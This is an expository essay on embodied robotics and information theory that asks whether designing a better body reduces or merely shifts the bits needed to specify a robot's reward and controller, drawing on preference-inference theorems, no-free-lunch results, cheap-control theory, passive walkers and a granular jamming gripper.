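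Clark adds that an animal's bodily form and biomechanics are part of its initial "model", along with the gross structure of its brain. If so, specification could move from the reward into the body as well as into expectations. But nobody in the debate says how many bits of preference a part of the body, such as a leg, would replace.

### Why behavior doesn't reveal the split

Without further assumptions, it is impossible to tell from a finished agent's behavior how much of its design is in the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, where they considered machines that infer what people want from what people do. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all the person's rationality and biases. For any policy and any reward, some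 planner turns that reward into that policy.

Three of their examples are deliberately silly. In the first, the person wants nothing and has a planner that ignores rewards and produces the observed behavior. In the second, the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do, and greedily collects it. In the third, the person hates doing all of it and has a planner that always picks the worst option.

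Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy, doesn't help here because the silly explanations are among the simplest. In any reasonable programming language, all three take only slightly more bits than the policy itself, while a sensible account of someone's goals and biases probably takes many more. Reversing both the reward and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original, so an observer can't use simplicity to tell what someone wants from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational, and can't get these from observation alone.

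An observer could describe McGeer's passive walker as wanting to walk and being very good at it, or as wanting nothing and having well-shaped legs. We know the second description is right because we know how McGeer built it. So we need a robot's design records to say how much specification went into each part, and animals have no such records.

The same argument also gives a lower bound. Running the planner on the reward yields the policy, so the two together must take at least about as many bits as the shortest description of the policy. This bound applies to a policy in a fixed world, so it doesn't show that the total work of specification is conserved when the body changes. A different body may produce the same walk with a simpler policy or with none. The planner in this setup also already includes whatever it needs to know about the world, whereas a robot that learns gets much of that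 from experience, without anyone having to write it down.

### A floor under body bits plus reward bits

Selection bits measure how narrowly a designer has to choose, and they allow a bound that includes the body. Suppose the prior, the learning algorithm and the test for success are fixed, and we have a list of all the candidate bodies and rewards. For each body b, let p(b) be the fraction of rewards that work with it. Let P be the average of p(b) over all the bodies, which is also the fraction of all body-and-reward pairs that work.

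Suppose the designer settles on a body with p(b) = p\*, and let q be the fraction of bodies that are at least as forgiving. Those bodies alone contribute at least q × p\* to the average, and the rest can't contribute less than zero. Therefore

q × p\* ≤ P, or q ≤ P/p\*

which is Markov's inequality. Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ q − log₂ p\* ≥ −log₂ P

The first term is the number of bits needed to select the body, and the second is the number needed to select the reward once the body is fixed. Their sum is at least −log₂ P. This means that a body that works with 2ᵏ times as many rewards as the average body takes at least k bits to select. Repeating the step with a third list extends the bound to the prior.

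Of the mathematical results that cover the body, this one best supports the conservation claim, but it applies to the list of designs as a whole. Suppose that 1 in 1,024 pairs of body and reward works, so the floor is 10 bits. If the robot already in the lab works with only 1 reward in 65,536, specifying its reward takes 16 bits, and a better body could save up to 6 of them. If it works with 1 reward in 64, specifying its reward takes 6 bits, and no search through the list of bodies can match that. In the earlier example, the springy leg took 9 bits, just above the floor of about 8.8 and well below the stiff leg's 12.

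A saving is therefore possible only if the existing body works with fewer rewards than the average alternative does. Most bodies can meet this condition, because a few very good ones can raise the average. For example, if 1 body in 1,000 works with every reward and the others work with none, 999 are below average.

Some combination of body and reward also comes close to the floor. For each threshold t, let q(t) be the fraction of bodies with p(b) at least t, and let M be the maximum of t × q(t). Since q(t) can never exceed 1 or M/t, integrating it from 0 to 1 gives P ≤ M(1 + ln(1/M)). With a floor of 10 bits, the best combination therefore needs between 10 and about 13.4 bits, so some alternative on the list must need fewer than the 16-bit robot. The choice of candidate list also largely fixes the lowest achievable total. Large reductions have to come from a good list, or from a world whose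 physics gives many of the bodies on it a high p(b).

### No free lunch and the "conservation of information"

A good list also needs a source, an idea with a long history in the theory of search. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, covers algorithms that search for good candidates by testing them one at a time without repeats. All such algorithms, including blind guessing, do equally well when averaged over every possible way of scoring the candidates.

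William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, and the engineer Robert Marks turned this into a theory of where successful searches come from. In *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009), they argue that a search can beat blind guessing on average only by using information about the particular problem. They measure a search's advantage as log₂(q/p), where p is the chance that a blind guess succeeds and q is the chance that the assisted search does. In *The Search for a Search* (2010), they describe a target hidden in one of 16 squares. A searcher tosses a coin to choose between the rightmost four squares and the bottom twelve, then guesses within the chosen region. If the target is in the bottom right corner, the chance of success rises from 1/16 to 1/6, a gain of 1.41 bits. If it is in the bottom left corner, the chance falls to 1/24, a loss of 0.59 bits.

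Usually a programmer who knows the problem supplies the useful information. If nobody has that knowledge, someone has to search for a good search. Dembski and Marks had already proved that the difficulty of this second search, measured in bits, is at least as large as the advantage it is meant to provide. Applied to robots, the argument is that a forgiving body shortens the search for a reward, but finding that body takes at least as many bits as it saves. The Markov bound gives the same result relative to the average body, and it doesn't depend on anyone's views about biology.

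Their stronger theorem, that the cost grows exponentially with the advantage, depends heavily on what the searcher chooses from. Suppose there are 1,024 squares and one target, and the searcher wants a 50% chance of success in one guess, which is a 9-bit advantage. If the strategy is drawn at random from all possible probability distributions over the squares, their formula gives a cost of 1,023 bits for finding such a strategy. If the searcher chooses among 512 boxes of two squares each, the cost is 9 bits. A roboticist choosing among legs and springs is surely closer to the second case, because that choice isn't a random draw from every possible distribution.

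Häggström (2007), in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*, objects to averaging uniformly over all possible score assignments. He was answering Dembski's earlier use of no free lunch against evolution. He shows that this averaging is the same as drawing each candidate's score independently at random, so the theorem amounts to the observation that no order of turning over cards helps to find the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck. Real landscapes are very different. Changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA usually leaves the person healthy. Under the uniform model, it would be as bad as replacing the whole genome with a random one, and given the human mutation rate, none of us would be here.

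In a 2005 preprint of the same paper, Häggström uses a thought experiment to answer the possible objection that the average treats all landscapes fairly because it includes both orderly and disorderly ones. Someone tests 1,000 widely separated pairs of neighboring candidates and finds that neighbors nearly always have similar scores. Any scientist would expect the next pair to be similar too. Under the uniform model, however, these results are worthless as evidence, and the next pair's scores will be as unrelated as ever.

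Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, answers complaints about averaging by counting problems instead. He proves that a given algorithm can succeed with probability at least q_min per guess on at most a fraction p/q_min of problems, where p is the probability that a blind guess succeeds. If p is 1 in 1,000, the algorithm can succeed at least half the time on at most 1 problem in 500. This bound holds whatever the real distribution of problems is. But that small fraction can still include most of the problems people actually meet, and Montañez grants that an algorithm has an advantage when the real distribution favors the problems that suit it.

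Häggström's criticism seems correct about real searches, and it applies to robots at least as well as to genomes, since a robot with legs one millimeter longer usually walks about as well as before. It doesn't refute the Markov bound, which holds however the good bodies are arranged. Orderliness changes the number of trials. Finding one correct setting among 1,024 by blind guessing takes about 512 attempts on average, but if each test shows whether the setting was too high or too low, 10 are enough. The choice is worth 10 selection bits either way, but in the second case the test results supply them and the designer only has to run the tests.

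Dembski would say that the orderliness is itself information and must have a source. The notes to a 2026 interview with him, ID the Future's *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins*, describe information in a search as redistributed from existing sources. Häggström thinks the orderliness needs no special explanation, because like causes tend to have like consequences. This disagreement matters a great deal for evolution but hardly matters for robot design, because the conservation claim is about what a designer must fix, and no designer has to arrange for similar legs to swing similarly.

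Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make a related argument about priors in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They prove that if the labels in a large dataset are random, then with high probability no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing, because random labels can't be compressed. Real labels can be compressed, often by a lot. They also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, rearranged them into images, and fed them to networks designed for vision. The networks still learned well enough for them to prove nontrivial guarantees about accuracy on new data. GPT-3 assigned higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions, and so did even language models with random, untrained weights. One general prior in favor of simplicity can therefore serve many unrelated problems, and a designer need not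 specify a new one for each.

This evidence comes from prediction, not from controlling robots. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that a preference for simplicity, which helps a learner predict what will happen, doesn't help anyone tell a goal from its opposite. The regularity of the world can make the prior and the controller easier to specify, but the agent can't learn from it what its designer wants.

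### What the mathematics leaves to evidence

None of these theorems implies that every design for a given behavior has the same total, which is what the conservation claim requires. The exact exchanges cover hints and preferences. For bodies, the result depends on physical facts that no theorem supplies: how forgiving the existing body is, how forgiving the alternatives are on average, and how smoothly performance changes as the body changes. The first two determine whether a new body can save any selection bits. The third strongly affects how many prototypes it takes to find such a body.

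The bound also takes the test for success as given. A body counts as forgiving if many rewards pass the test with it, so if the test accepts a humanoid that hops along backward, a body that hops easily will seem to reduce the work of specification more than it does. Writing a test that rejects such behavior is also specification work, and the inequality doesn't include the bits it requires.

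## How a body's physics reduces the controller it needs

A designer can be less precise about a controller when many different controllers would make the body move in the same way. If a robot's knee can turn only three degrees in one time step, commands to turn it by 20 degrees and by 25 degrees have the same effect, so the designer doesn't need to choose correctly between them. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay use this kind of redundancy in *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* to work out how large a controller has to be.

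### Many policies, one behavior

They describe the sensorimotor loop with three sets of probabilities:

- the sensor channel β(w; s), the probability of sensor reading s when the world is in state w
- the policy π(s; a), the probability of action a given reading s
- the world channel α(w, a; w′), the probability that action a takes the world from state w to state w′

The "world" includes the robot's own body. Multiplying the three and adding up over all readings and actions gives the probability that the world goes from one state to another:

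P(w; w′) = Σₛ Σₐ β(w; s) π(s; a) α(w, a; w′)

These probabilities define the robot's behavior, so two policies that send different motor commands count as the same behavior if the body moves identically.

The body and its surroundings fix α and β, which leaves the designer of the controller only π. With |S| possible readings and |A| possible actions, a policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, since the probabilities of the actions must add up to one for each reading. The embodied behavior dimension, d, counts the independent ways in which changing those numbers can change the behavior. It obeys

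d ≤ rank(β) · rank(α)

where rank(β) is roughly the number of independent distinctions the sensors can make, and rank(α) is roughly the number of independent ways in which the effects of actions can differ.

In the researchers' example, an agent with two simple eyes moves through a maze of 400 squares. Each eye can produce 8 values, so there are 64 conceivable pairs, but only 15 ever occur because both eyes respond to the same walls to the north and south. If the agent can move in four directions, rank(α) is at most 3 and d is at most 45. A policy that covers all 64 pairs has 192 free numbers, so at least 147 of them have no effect.

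In a smaller case, a robot with four possible sensor readings and four possible commands has 4⁴ = 256 fixed rules for responding. If the commands have only two distinct effects, the rules produce just 16 behaviors, with 16 rules for each. Selecting a rule that gives the right behavior then takes 4 bits instead of 8.

A low d helps only if the body can still produce the wanted behavior, and that depends on whoever designed the body. A robot with disconnected motors has d = 0, so any controller is sufficient, but the robot cannot walk. Conversely, more capable bodies often require more sophisticated controllers to make full use of them, according to the survey *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025).

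Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay used d to calculate the size of a controller built as a conditional restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network. It has k on-off inputs from the sensors, n on-off outputs to the motors and m hidden units in between, and its outputs are partly random. To represent every possible policy, the network needs at least about 2ᵏ⁺ⁿ/(k + n + 1) hidden units, and ½ · 2ᵏ(2ⁿ − 1) are enough. To produce every behavior the body is capable of, |S| + d − 1 hidden units are enough.

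The proof is geometric. A cube's faces alone cast the same shadow on a wall as the solid cube. Likewise, the set of behaviors is a d-dimensional shadow of the much larger set of policies, and the d-dimensional faces of the larger set are enough to cast the whole shadow. The policies on those faces use at most |S| + d combinations of a reading and an action. A network with m hidden units can handle any m + 1 such combinations.

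### The six-legged robot

The researchers tested the formula on a simulated hexapod, a six-legged robot with two moving joints per leg. They divided each joint's range into 16 levels, which four on-off units can encode, so the network has 48 inputs and 48 outputs. For a network of that size, the formula that ignores the body gives about 2⁹⁵ (4 × 10²⁸) hidden units.

They wanted only one behavior, the tripod gait, in which the robot moves its legs in two groups of three. A simple controller produced it by sending a sine wave to each joint, without using sensors. The researchers recorded 100,000 time steps of this gait and discarded the rarest sensor readings until 80% of the data remained. This left 63 distinct readings out of 2⁴⁸ conceivable ones. From the same recording, they estimated that d was 3, so they predicted that the controller would need 63 + 3 − 1 = 65 hidden units.

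Then they trained 100 networks of each size from 1 to 100 hidden units to imitate the gait. Each network got ten attempts to walk for 30 seconds. The original gait covered 20.6 meters in that time, and the best networks came close with around 65 hidden units.

### Where the reduction comes from

A rough calculation suggests that most of the reduction from 2⁹⁵ hidden units to 65 comes from requiring only one gait, rather than from having a body. Suppose that in one time step each of the 12 joints can stay where it is or move one level up or down. The robot can then reach at most 3¹² = 531,441 postures, or about 2¹⁹, from any given posture. With 2⁴⁸ possible readings, d is at most about 2⁶⁷, so about 2⁶⁷ hidden units would be enough for everything this body can do on flat ground. The limits on joint movement therefore reduce the number from 2⁹⁵ to about 2⁶⁷, and requiring only one gait reduces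 it further to about 2⁶.

The first of these reductions is a real gain from physics that nobody had to specify in the controller. But almost any jointed robot has such limits, whatever its shape, so they are weak evidence for the value of a clever body design. No engineer would consider starting from 2⁹⁵, either, and the researchers say that a network able to represent every policy is infeasible in practice.

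The figure of 65 hidden units also depends less on the hexapod's body than it seems. The proof relies on a result that 62 hidden units are enough for any table that assigns one action to each of 63 readings, whatever robot the network controls. The 63 readings are not many more than the 50 time steps in one cycle of the gait. Only the remaining 3 hidden units come from d, and the researchers attribute the randomness behind d mainly to the rounding of sensor values into 16 levels. They estimated d from a recording of one gait, so it also doesn't cover commands that the sine waves never produced.

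The hexapod's dynamics could do little to help anyway, because inertia plays no significant role in this gait and the researchers made the joints strong enough for each leg to lift the whole body. In this respect the robot is more like Asimo than McGeer's walker. The 2014 preprint of *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* adds that the researchers' method of estimating d works here because the ground is flat and featureless, so the next joint angles depend only on the current angles and the commands.

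The match between the prediction and the experiment is encouraging but isn't a strict test. The theorem guarantees that 65 hidden units are enough, but it doesn't rule out fewer. A smaller network that produced poor walking may just have needed better training. The prediction also depends on keeping 80% of the data, since keeping more would have added sensor readings and raised the predicted number of units, though the researchers chose this threshold before they saw the results.

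The theorem's main limitation as a guide to the total work of specification is that it takes α and β as given. Someone had to model the hexapod's legs on an insect's, set the range of its knees at −15° to 25°, and choose 16 levels per sensor. Someone also had to write the gait, which was already a working controller. Its 12 sine waves take a few dozen numbers to write down, whereas a network with 65 hidden units has 6,353 adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers, so a smaller network needs less data and computing time but spares the designer few decisions. The designer still has to choose the number of hidden units.

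### Springs and soft bodies

Passive walkers are a better place to look for useful dynamics. *Softness is Something You also Need! Why Compliance Helps Control* (Bonsignorio, Barletta and colleagues, 2026) relates the length of a control program to the volume of the set of states (combinations of angles and speeds) from which a walker can keep walking. One might expect a springy joint to help by shrinking this set, leaving fewer situations to control.

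In the simplified model used by Bonsignorio and colleagues, adding a spring to the leg doesn't reduce the volume of states open to it. Every state open to the stiff leg is still open to the springy one, because the spring may be at rest. But the springy leg spends less time in energetic states. If the walker has at most an energy E, the average energy of the leg's main swing falls from E/2 to E/3, because the spring takes up a share. Bonsignorio and colleagues conclude that volume alone is too crude a measure of how hard a body is to control.

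The two averages come from sampling the allowed states uniformly, without simulating any walking, and in this calculation they are the same for every spring stiffness. The model therefore suggests one way softness could make control easier, but an engineer can't use it to choose a spring.

The simulated soft robots in Zhang's study provide more direct evidence, because they can move only by deforming their bodies against the ground. Zhang tried controllers of increasing complexity on 119 bodies. For walking on flat ground, the median score was 0.06 when the robots held one position, 1.26 when all their actuators followed a single rhythm, and 2.96 when they followed a traveling wave with four adjustable numbers and no sensors. Trained neural networks reached 6.81. In a box-carrying task, the wave did about as well as the networks, with a median of 1.08 against 1.06, although longer training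 might have helped the networks.

The search for the four numbers took 48 attempts of up to 500 time steps each, and Zhang repeated it three times for each body. Training a network took 600,000 steps. If the shorter test showed which bodies were worth a full training run, finding a good body could take much less computation.

The quick test does not predict very well how a body will do with a trained network. Across 874 bodies, the scores with the simple wave and with trained networks shared 39% of their variance in walking, 33% in carrying and 10% in going down stairs. The body's shape is even less useful. When Zhang tried to predict the wave scores from nine geometric features, such as compactness and the width of the contact with the ground, the predictions were in most cases worse than guessing the average.

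### Measuring the body's share directly

The size of the controller may be a poor measure of how much the body contributes. In *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, Zahedi and Ay (2013) point out that McGeer's walker has no computer and the four-legged robot BigDog has one, but both owe much of their behavior to their bodies. They propose measuring how much the body and environment contribute to what happens next, whatever the controller is like.

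Their measures use conditional mutual information. I(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits that X reveals about Y when Z is already known. Let W be the current state of the world, including the body, W′ the next state, A the action, and N the number of possible states. The two basic measures are

MC_A = 1 − I(W′; A | W) / log₂N

MC_W = I(W′; W | A) / log₂N

MC_A is high if the action has little effect on the next state, and MC_W is high if the current state has a large effect on it. Both range from 0 to 1 and are high for a body that keeps moving by itself.

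The two measures can also disagree completely. If the next state is a coin toss that depends on neither the action nor the current state, MC_A is 1 and MC_W is 0. Both can be 1 for a robot that stays wherever someone puts it and whose motors have no effect. Zahedi and Ay say they aren't trying to measure the quality of a behavior. That is reasonable for studying an animal or robot that already does something useful, but a designer can't assume that a high score means there is less to specify. The measures' bits also describe how predictable one time step is, so they can't be subtracted from the bits needed to write down or select a design.

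A robot usually can't observe the whole state of the world, so researchers often replace W with the sensor reading S. Langer and Ay used I(S′; S | A) to study simulated agents on a racetrack in *How Morphological Computation shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents* (2021). Each agent has two feelers that detect walls, and it dies if its body touches a wall. Langer and Ay varied the length of the feelers from 0.5 to 2.75 units and computed policies that made the agents likely to survive.

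Langer and Ay compared the body's contribution with integrated information, which here measures how much each of the controller's two nodes depends on what the other was doing one step earlier. As the feelers got longer, the body's contribution rose and integrated information fell. They liken this to navigation at sea. A sailor who steers by the stars has to combine several pieces of information, while a bird with a magnetic sense doesn't. A sailor with a modern navigation system also has less to work out, because the complexity has shifted into the equipment.

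The experiment doesn't show that the two amounts balance, although its result resembles the conservation claim. Langer and Ay also computed a total for the information flowing through the agent and its world, and it mostly rose as the feelers got longer. More importantly, the same opposite trends appeared in agents whose controllers weren't connected to their motors, and so were doing no work that the body could have taken over.

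A larger contribution from the body didn't always help the agents, either. They survived best with feelers between 1.25 and 2.25 units long, but the body's measured contribution kept rising with longer feelers. Very long feelers touch a wall almost all the time, so the next reading is easy to predict and not very useful.

There is still no agreed measure of how much a body simplifies control. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026) calls this an open challenge and proposes to judge bodies by how quickly and how well controllers learn to use them. *The body is not there to compute* (2025) accepts that a good body simplifies control but denies that the body computes anything.

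### Learning takes more controller than performing

An agent whose body needs only a simple controller once it has learned a task may need a more complex one while it is learning. Langer and Ay tested this in their 2022 paper with similar agents on the same kind of racetrack. This time, an agent that touched a wall was stuck until it turned far enough away, and its success rate was the share of 20,000 time steps it spent unstuck.

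Some agents planned with an accurate world model, a set of probabilities for the next sensor reading taken directly from their recorded experience. Others had to learn an internal model while learning how to behave. Langer and Ay built a version of each kind with a split controller, in which the two nodes couldn't pass information to each other. The average success rates were as follows.

| World model | Connected controller | Split controller |
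|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 33.83% | 33.69% |
| Learned by the agent | 15.21% | 8.01% |

Splitting the controller made almost no difference to agents with an accurate model, but it left those that had to learn their model barely better than agents that moved at random, which had a success rate of 7.95%. Langer and Ay counted an agent that had to learn its model as successful if its rate was above 16.8%. A third of those with connected controllers passed this threshold, but only 2.1% of those with split controllers did. These few had more complex internal models, which combined the information that their controllers couldn't.

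As the successful agents with connected controllers learned, their integrated information rose for roughly the first 400 steps and then fell to between 0.05 and 0.15. In the unsuccessful agents, it stayed between about 0.30 and 0.38. The body contributed more in the successful group, at 1.64 compared with 1.5. Langer and Ay's explanation is that an agent needs a complex controller to learn how its body interacts with the world, and can rely on that interaction afterwards. They compare the agent to a child who has to discover that a bicycle is easier to balance at higher speed.

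Langer and Ay sorted the agents by their results, so the difference between successful and unsuccessful agents is only a correlation. In a further experiment, they varied the accuracy of the agents' world models directly, by letting agents update the models for between 50 and 20,000 steps and then freezing them. The longer an agent could update its model, the more its body contributed and the less its controller influenced its behavior.

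The comparison between split and connected controllers is good evidence too, because only the wiring differs. The comparison between the table's two rows is less reliable, because agents that learned their own models also used a modified learning algorithm. Even the connected agents that learned their own models were stuck about 85% of the time on average. Langer and Ay acknowledge that the task is simple and that harder ones might require a complex controller even after learning.

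The simplest controller that can perform a task may therefore be too simple to learn it. A designer who gives a robot a very good body and simplifies its controller to match could end up with a robot that never discovers what its body can do. But the extra complexity needn't require much extra specification. The connected controller differs from the split one by two connections, which take very little effort to add, and the agents learn from experience how to use them. A controller large enough to learn is therefore likely to require mostly data and computing time.

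None of these reductions extends to specifying the goal. The hexapod's networks copied a gait that someone had already written, and Langer and Ay gave their agents the same goal of not touching walls, whatever their feeler length. In the 2021 experiments, the agents only had to survive the next two moves and didn't have to make progress around the track. With some feeler lengths, the computed policies hardly used the sensors. In cases like this, a simple controller may reflect a goal that was too easy rather than a well-designed body.

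## What it costs to design the body and its sensors

McGeer's passive walker has no controller, so almost everything its designer had to specify is in the body. In *Passive Dynamic Walking* (1990), McGeer also calculated how much each feature of that body matters. The walker is therefore one of the few machines for which we can estimate how much work it takes to design a body.

### McGeer's walker

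McGeer starts with a wagon wheel that has lost its rim. On level ground the wheel soon stops, because it loses energy each time a spoke hits the ground. On a slope, gravity replaces the lost energy and the wheel settles into a steady speed. McGeer's walker keeps two of the spokes as legs, hinged at the hip, and each leg has a curved piece of rim as its foot. While one foot rolls along the ground, the other leg swings forward like a pendulum and arrives in time to take the weight. In the ideal version, a step takes about 65% of the leg's full pendulum period, however long the step is, so nobody has to program the timing.

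Nobody has to program corrections either. McGeer calculated that on a 2.5% slope, each step reduces an error in the test machine's speed to about 70% of its previous size, and a mismatch between speed and step length to about 83%.

The machine McGeer tested had no knees, so tiny motors lifted its feet to stop them from scraping the ground. The motors didn't drive the walking, but they wasted about 3 joules per step, 15 times as much as the walking itself used. McGeer's calculations showed that passive knees could also keep the feet clear of the ground, though over a somewhat narrower range of designs.

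He then varied the design on paper and found that some features matter much more than others:

- Foot radius: larger feet let the machine walk on gentler slopes. Very small feet made the gait unstable in one example, but other leg designs walk even on points.
- Height of the leg's center of mass: if it is too close to the hip, the leg swings forward too slowly to catch the machine. If it is too low, each footfall wastes so much energy that the gait may disappear.
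- Hip mass: extra weight at the hip improves efficiency and resistance to pushes, and can rescue a leg whose mass is too low.
- Hip friction: even a little can destroy the gait, so the test machine had ball bearings.
- Forward or backward offset of the leg's mass: this has to be within narrow limits, and a few millimeters make a noticeable difference. Moving the mass backward can also compensate for friction in the hip.
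- Differences between the legs: with a 10% difference in mass the machine still walks, but its gait repeats only every four steps.

These results suggest that specifying the body takes few selection bits. Suppose a designer would consider placing the leg's mass anywhere within 5 centimeters of its axis, and only a 3-millimeter band works. Choosing that band takes about 5 bits. If each of the other five features takes 1 or 2 bits, the whole body takes between 10 and 15. These numbers are guesses, but they fit McGeer's remark that walking cycles exist over a wide range of designs.

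The total is low partly because McGeer got the idea from a toy that walks down shallow slopes, so he didn't have to search all possible machines for two-legged walkers. His equations also shortened the search, since a computer needed only about five rounds of calculation to find a given body's gait, if there was one. But someone had to derive the equations, and they predicted the test machine's gait poorly until McGeer added a term for rolling friction, which he chose to fit the results.

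The test for success was also lenient, since a walker only had to walk down a ramp after a person started it properly. If someone stands it upright and lets go, it falls over. Many passive walkers tolerate an error of only a few percent in the starting speed of the supporting leg, although McGeer says people learn to launch them with little or no practice. A typical design survives a push about a quarter as strong as the push needed to topple a similar machine standing still with its legs locked apart.

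### Replacing the slope with motors

*Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three robots that walk on level ground using little power. The Cornell University robot pushes off with its ankles, and the Delft robot swings its legs with air-powered artificial muscles at the hip. The third, from MIT, learns to use its ankles. Ranger, a later Cornell robot, has four legs that move in pairs, so it walks like a biped. *Low-bandwidth reflex-based control for lower power walking* (Bhounsule, Cortell and colleagues, 2013) reports that Ranger walked 65.2 kilometers in about 31 hours on a single battery charge.

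| Robot | Control code | Sensing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell biped | 68 lines | About 20 bits per step | About 30% of launches worked when it was best tuned |
| Delft biped | About 30 lines | About 6 bits per second | Most launches by an experienced person worked |
| Ranger | About 10,000 lines | About 30 sensors | 186,076 steps without anyone touching it |

The first two programs are very short, but writing them wasn't most of the work. Collins and colleagues write that developing the passive walkers was "by far the bulk of our efforts", and that adding power afterwards was a small step. For the Cornell biped, they tried feet with various curves and stiffnesses, and only one design let it walk successfully. They don't say how many they tried, so we can't calculate the selection bits. On average, about one mechanical part broke per day of testing.

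This is good evidence that work moved from the controller into the body. It doesn't show that the total stayed the same, because nobody recorded how long an equally simple robot with a conventional controller would have taken. The Cornell biped was also a one-off prototype with a budget of $10,000.

The MIT robot is the most informative of the three about learning. Its designers left out knees to reduce the number of situations the learning algorithm had to handle. Before letting the robot learn, they adjusted its feet in simulation and checked that it could walk down a ramp with its ankles locked. The robot could already walk downhill with a controller whose outputs were all zero, and it learned to walk on flat ground within minutes, without any training in simulation. The learned controller was more stable than any the researchers could design by hand.

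The body produced the steps, so the learning objective only had to cover how well the robot corrected errors from one step to the next. This reduced the work of specification, but the researchers still had to choose a standard of good correction and write a script that kicked the robot into random starting positions. They also added an estimate of future reward, without which learning was extremely slow.

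Bhounsule and colleagues found that even the best passive walkers were unreliable in the laboratory, and that powered robots based on them had the same problem. They know of no way to make passive walking much more stable, and suspect that its early success misled some researchers, including themselves. Ranger therefore relies on a controller for balance, though its curved feet and springs still save energy.

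The researchers designed this controller in a simulation, which required accurate measurements of the hardware. One motor's electrical resistance was nearly twice the value on its specification sheet. Success also depended on dozens of small choices, including the glue and the method of washing off soldering residue. *How one might realize practical, energy-efficient legged robots* (Bhounsule, Cortell and Ruina, 2012) reports that Ranger walked 0.6 miles in December 2006. The record walk of 40.5 miles came almost four and a half years later, in May 2011.

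Comparing 68 lines with 10,000 exaggerates the difference, because most of Ranger's code handles measurement, motor control and communication between its processors, and only a small part is logic for walking. But the robots with the shortest controllers also had to meet a much easier standard. All these robots do very little besides walk, and Ranger walks only on level ground, with a person steering it by radio.

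### A gripper that tolerates almost anything

A body with a very simple controller can work outside a narrow niche. In *Universal robotic gripper based on the jamming of granular material*, Brown, Rodenberg and colleagues (2010) replaced a robot's hand with a rubber bag of ground coffee. The arm presses the bag onto an object, and the loose grains flow around it. A pump then removes air from the bag, which locks the grains together. The bag shrinks by less than 0.5% in volume, but that is enough to pinch the object firmly.

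Using a hand with fingers requires deciding where each finger should go and how hard it should press. The coffee gripper requires no such decisions and has no touch sensors. It picked up light bulbs, bottle caps, foam ear plugs and many other objects in all ten attempts with each. It could also hold a raw egg. It failed with thin disks lying flat, large hemispheres and cotton balls.

Brown and colleagues explain why the arm doesn't need to be precise. Let θ be the angle from the top of a sphere to the edge of the bag's contact with it, and μ the friction coefficient of the rubber. When the bag squeezes with force N, friction can support a load of about

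N(μ sin θ − cos θ)

which is positive once tan θ is greater than 1/μ. For this rubber μ is about 1, so the bag only has to reach a little more than 45 degrees around the sphere. The exact position beyond that affects how strong the grip is, but not whether there is one.

Choosing the filling also takes very few selection bits, because a range of materials will work. Early prototypes used rice, couscous and even ground-up tires, and the designers settled on coffee because it is light and jams well.

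The grain-filled gripper is better evidence for the reduction claim than any of the walkers. The object determines the shape of the grip, so one gripper can handle objects its designer never had in mind. Little of the work that a hand's controller would have done seems to reappear in the design of the bag. Someone still had to think of it, though. Other engineers had already proposed gripping with bags of grains, but the idea never caught on because they didn't explain how it worked or measure how well. A person or another program also still has to decide what to pick up and where to put it.

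### Why complex bodies are expensive

The coffee bag can bend in countless ways, but nobody has to control them individually. Most complicated bodies are less convenient. Hoffmann and Müller (2017), in *Simple or complex bodies*, argue that soft or many-jointed bodies could simplify control a lot but don't do so automatically. They can be harder to model, build and control. Control engineers prefer machines whose response is proportional to the command and doesn't change over time, and a humanlike body is close to the opposite.

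Changing the body also enlarges the search. A hand with ten fingers could grasp things in new ways, but the designer would have to search through many more combinations of hand and controller. Without a model of the body's physics, the designer has to build several bodies and test each with a controller, even though not needing a model is supposed to be an advantage of using those physics. The alternative is to write a model, but Hoffmann and Müller cite researchers who found models of fast-running robots too crude to guide detailed design. McGeer largely avoided this problem because his walker has few parts and simple equations.

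Part of the work of designing a body can be searching for good physical parameters, as a simulated balancing task shows. In *A Study of Morphological Computation by using Probabilistic Inference for Motor Planning*, Rückert and Neumann modeled a person as a chain of four links, 2 meters tall and weighing 70 kilograms. After a push at the shoulder, the model had to return to upright. The researchers varied the friction in the joints and used a planning algorithm to find a controller for each value. With no friction, the joints overshot. With a friction coefficient of 30, stabilizing the body took more energy. A coefficient of 12 gave the smoothest changes in torque, and values in that range allowed a simpler controller, whose settings varied less during the movement.

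When Rückert and Neumann used a single fixed controller for all the bodies, they couldn't tell which friction was best. They needed a sophisticated algorithm to find the body that reduced the need for complex control, though the finished design may be simple. People also had to supply a model of the body's dynamics and a cost function with weights for posture, speed and effort.

### Whether anything moves between body and controller

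People often describe this as "offloading" computation from the brain to the body. Müller and Hoffmann point out in *What Is Morphological Computation* that this could mean either that a good body reduces the total computation a task needs, or that the total stays constant and the body takes over a share. These are the reduction and conservation claims, applied to computation instead of specification.

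Müller and Hoffmann consider it misleading to describe design as shifting work between the brain and the body. In their other article, they say it is hard to think of a real case where an engineer could solve a task through either one and smoothly shift the work to the other. A gecko can climb smooth walls because each hair on its toes has hundreds of tiny tips, which get close enough to the surface for molecular forces to hold it. No control program would let a gecko with ordinary feet do the same.

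This is a problem for the conservation claim, which assumes that any work removed from the controller goes into the body. If only one kind of body can produce a behavior, there is no design with a longer controller to compare it with, so we can't tell how much work moved. Even the walking robots aren't really interchangeable. Bhounsule and colleagues estimate that Asimo used 16 times as much energy as the Cornell biped for the same weight and distance, but Asimo could climb stairs and the biped could only walk forward.

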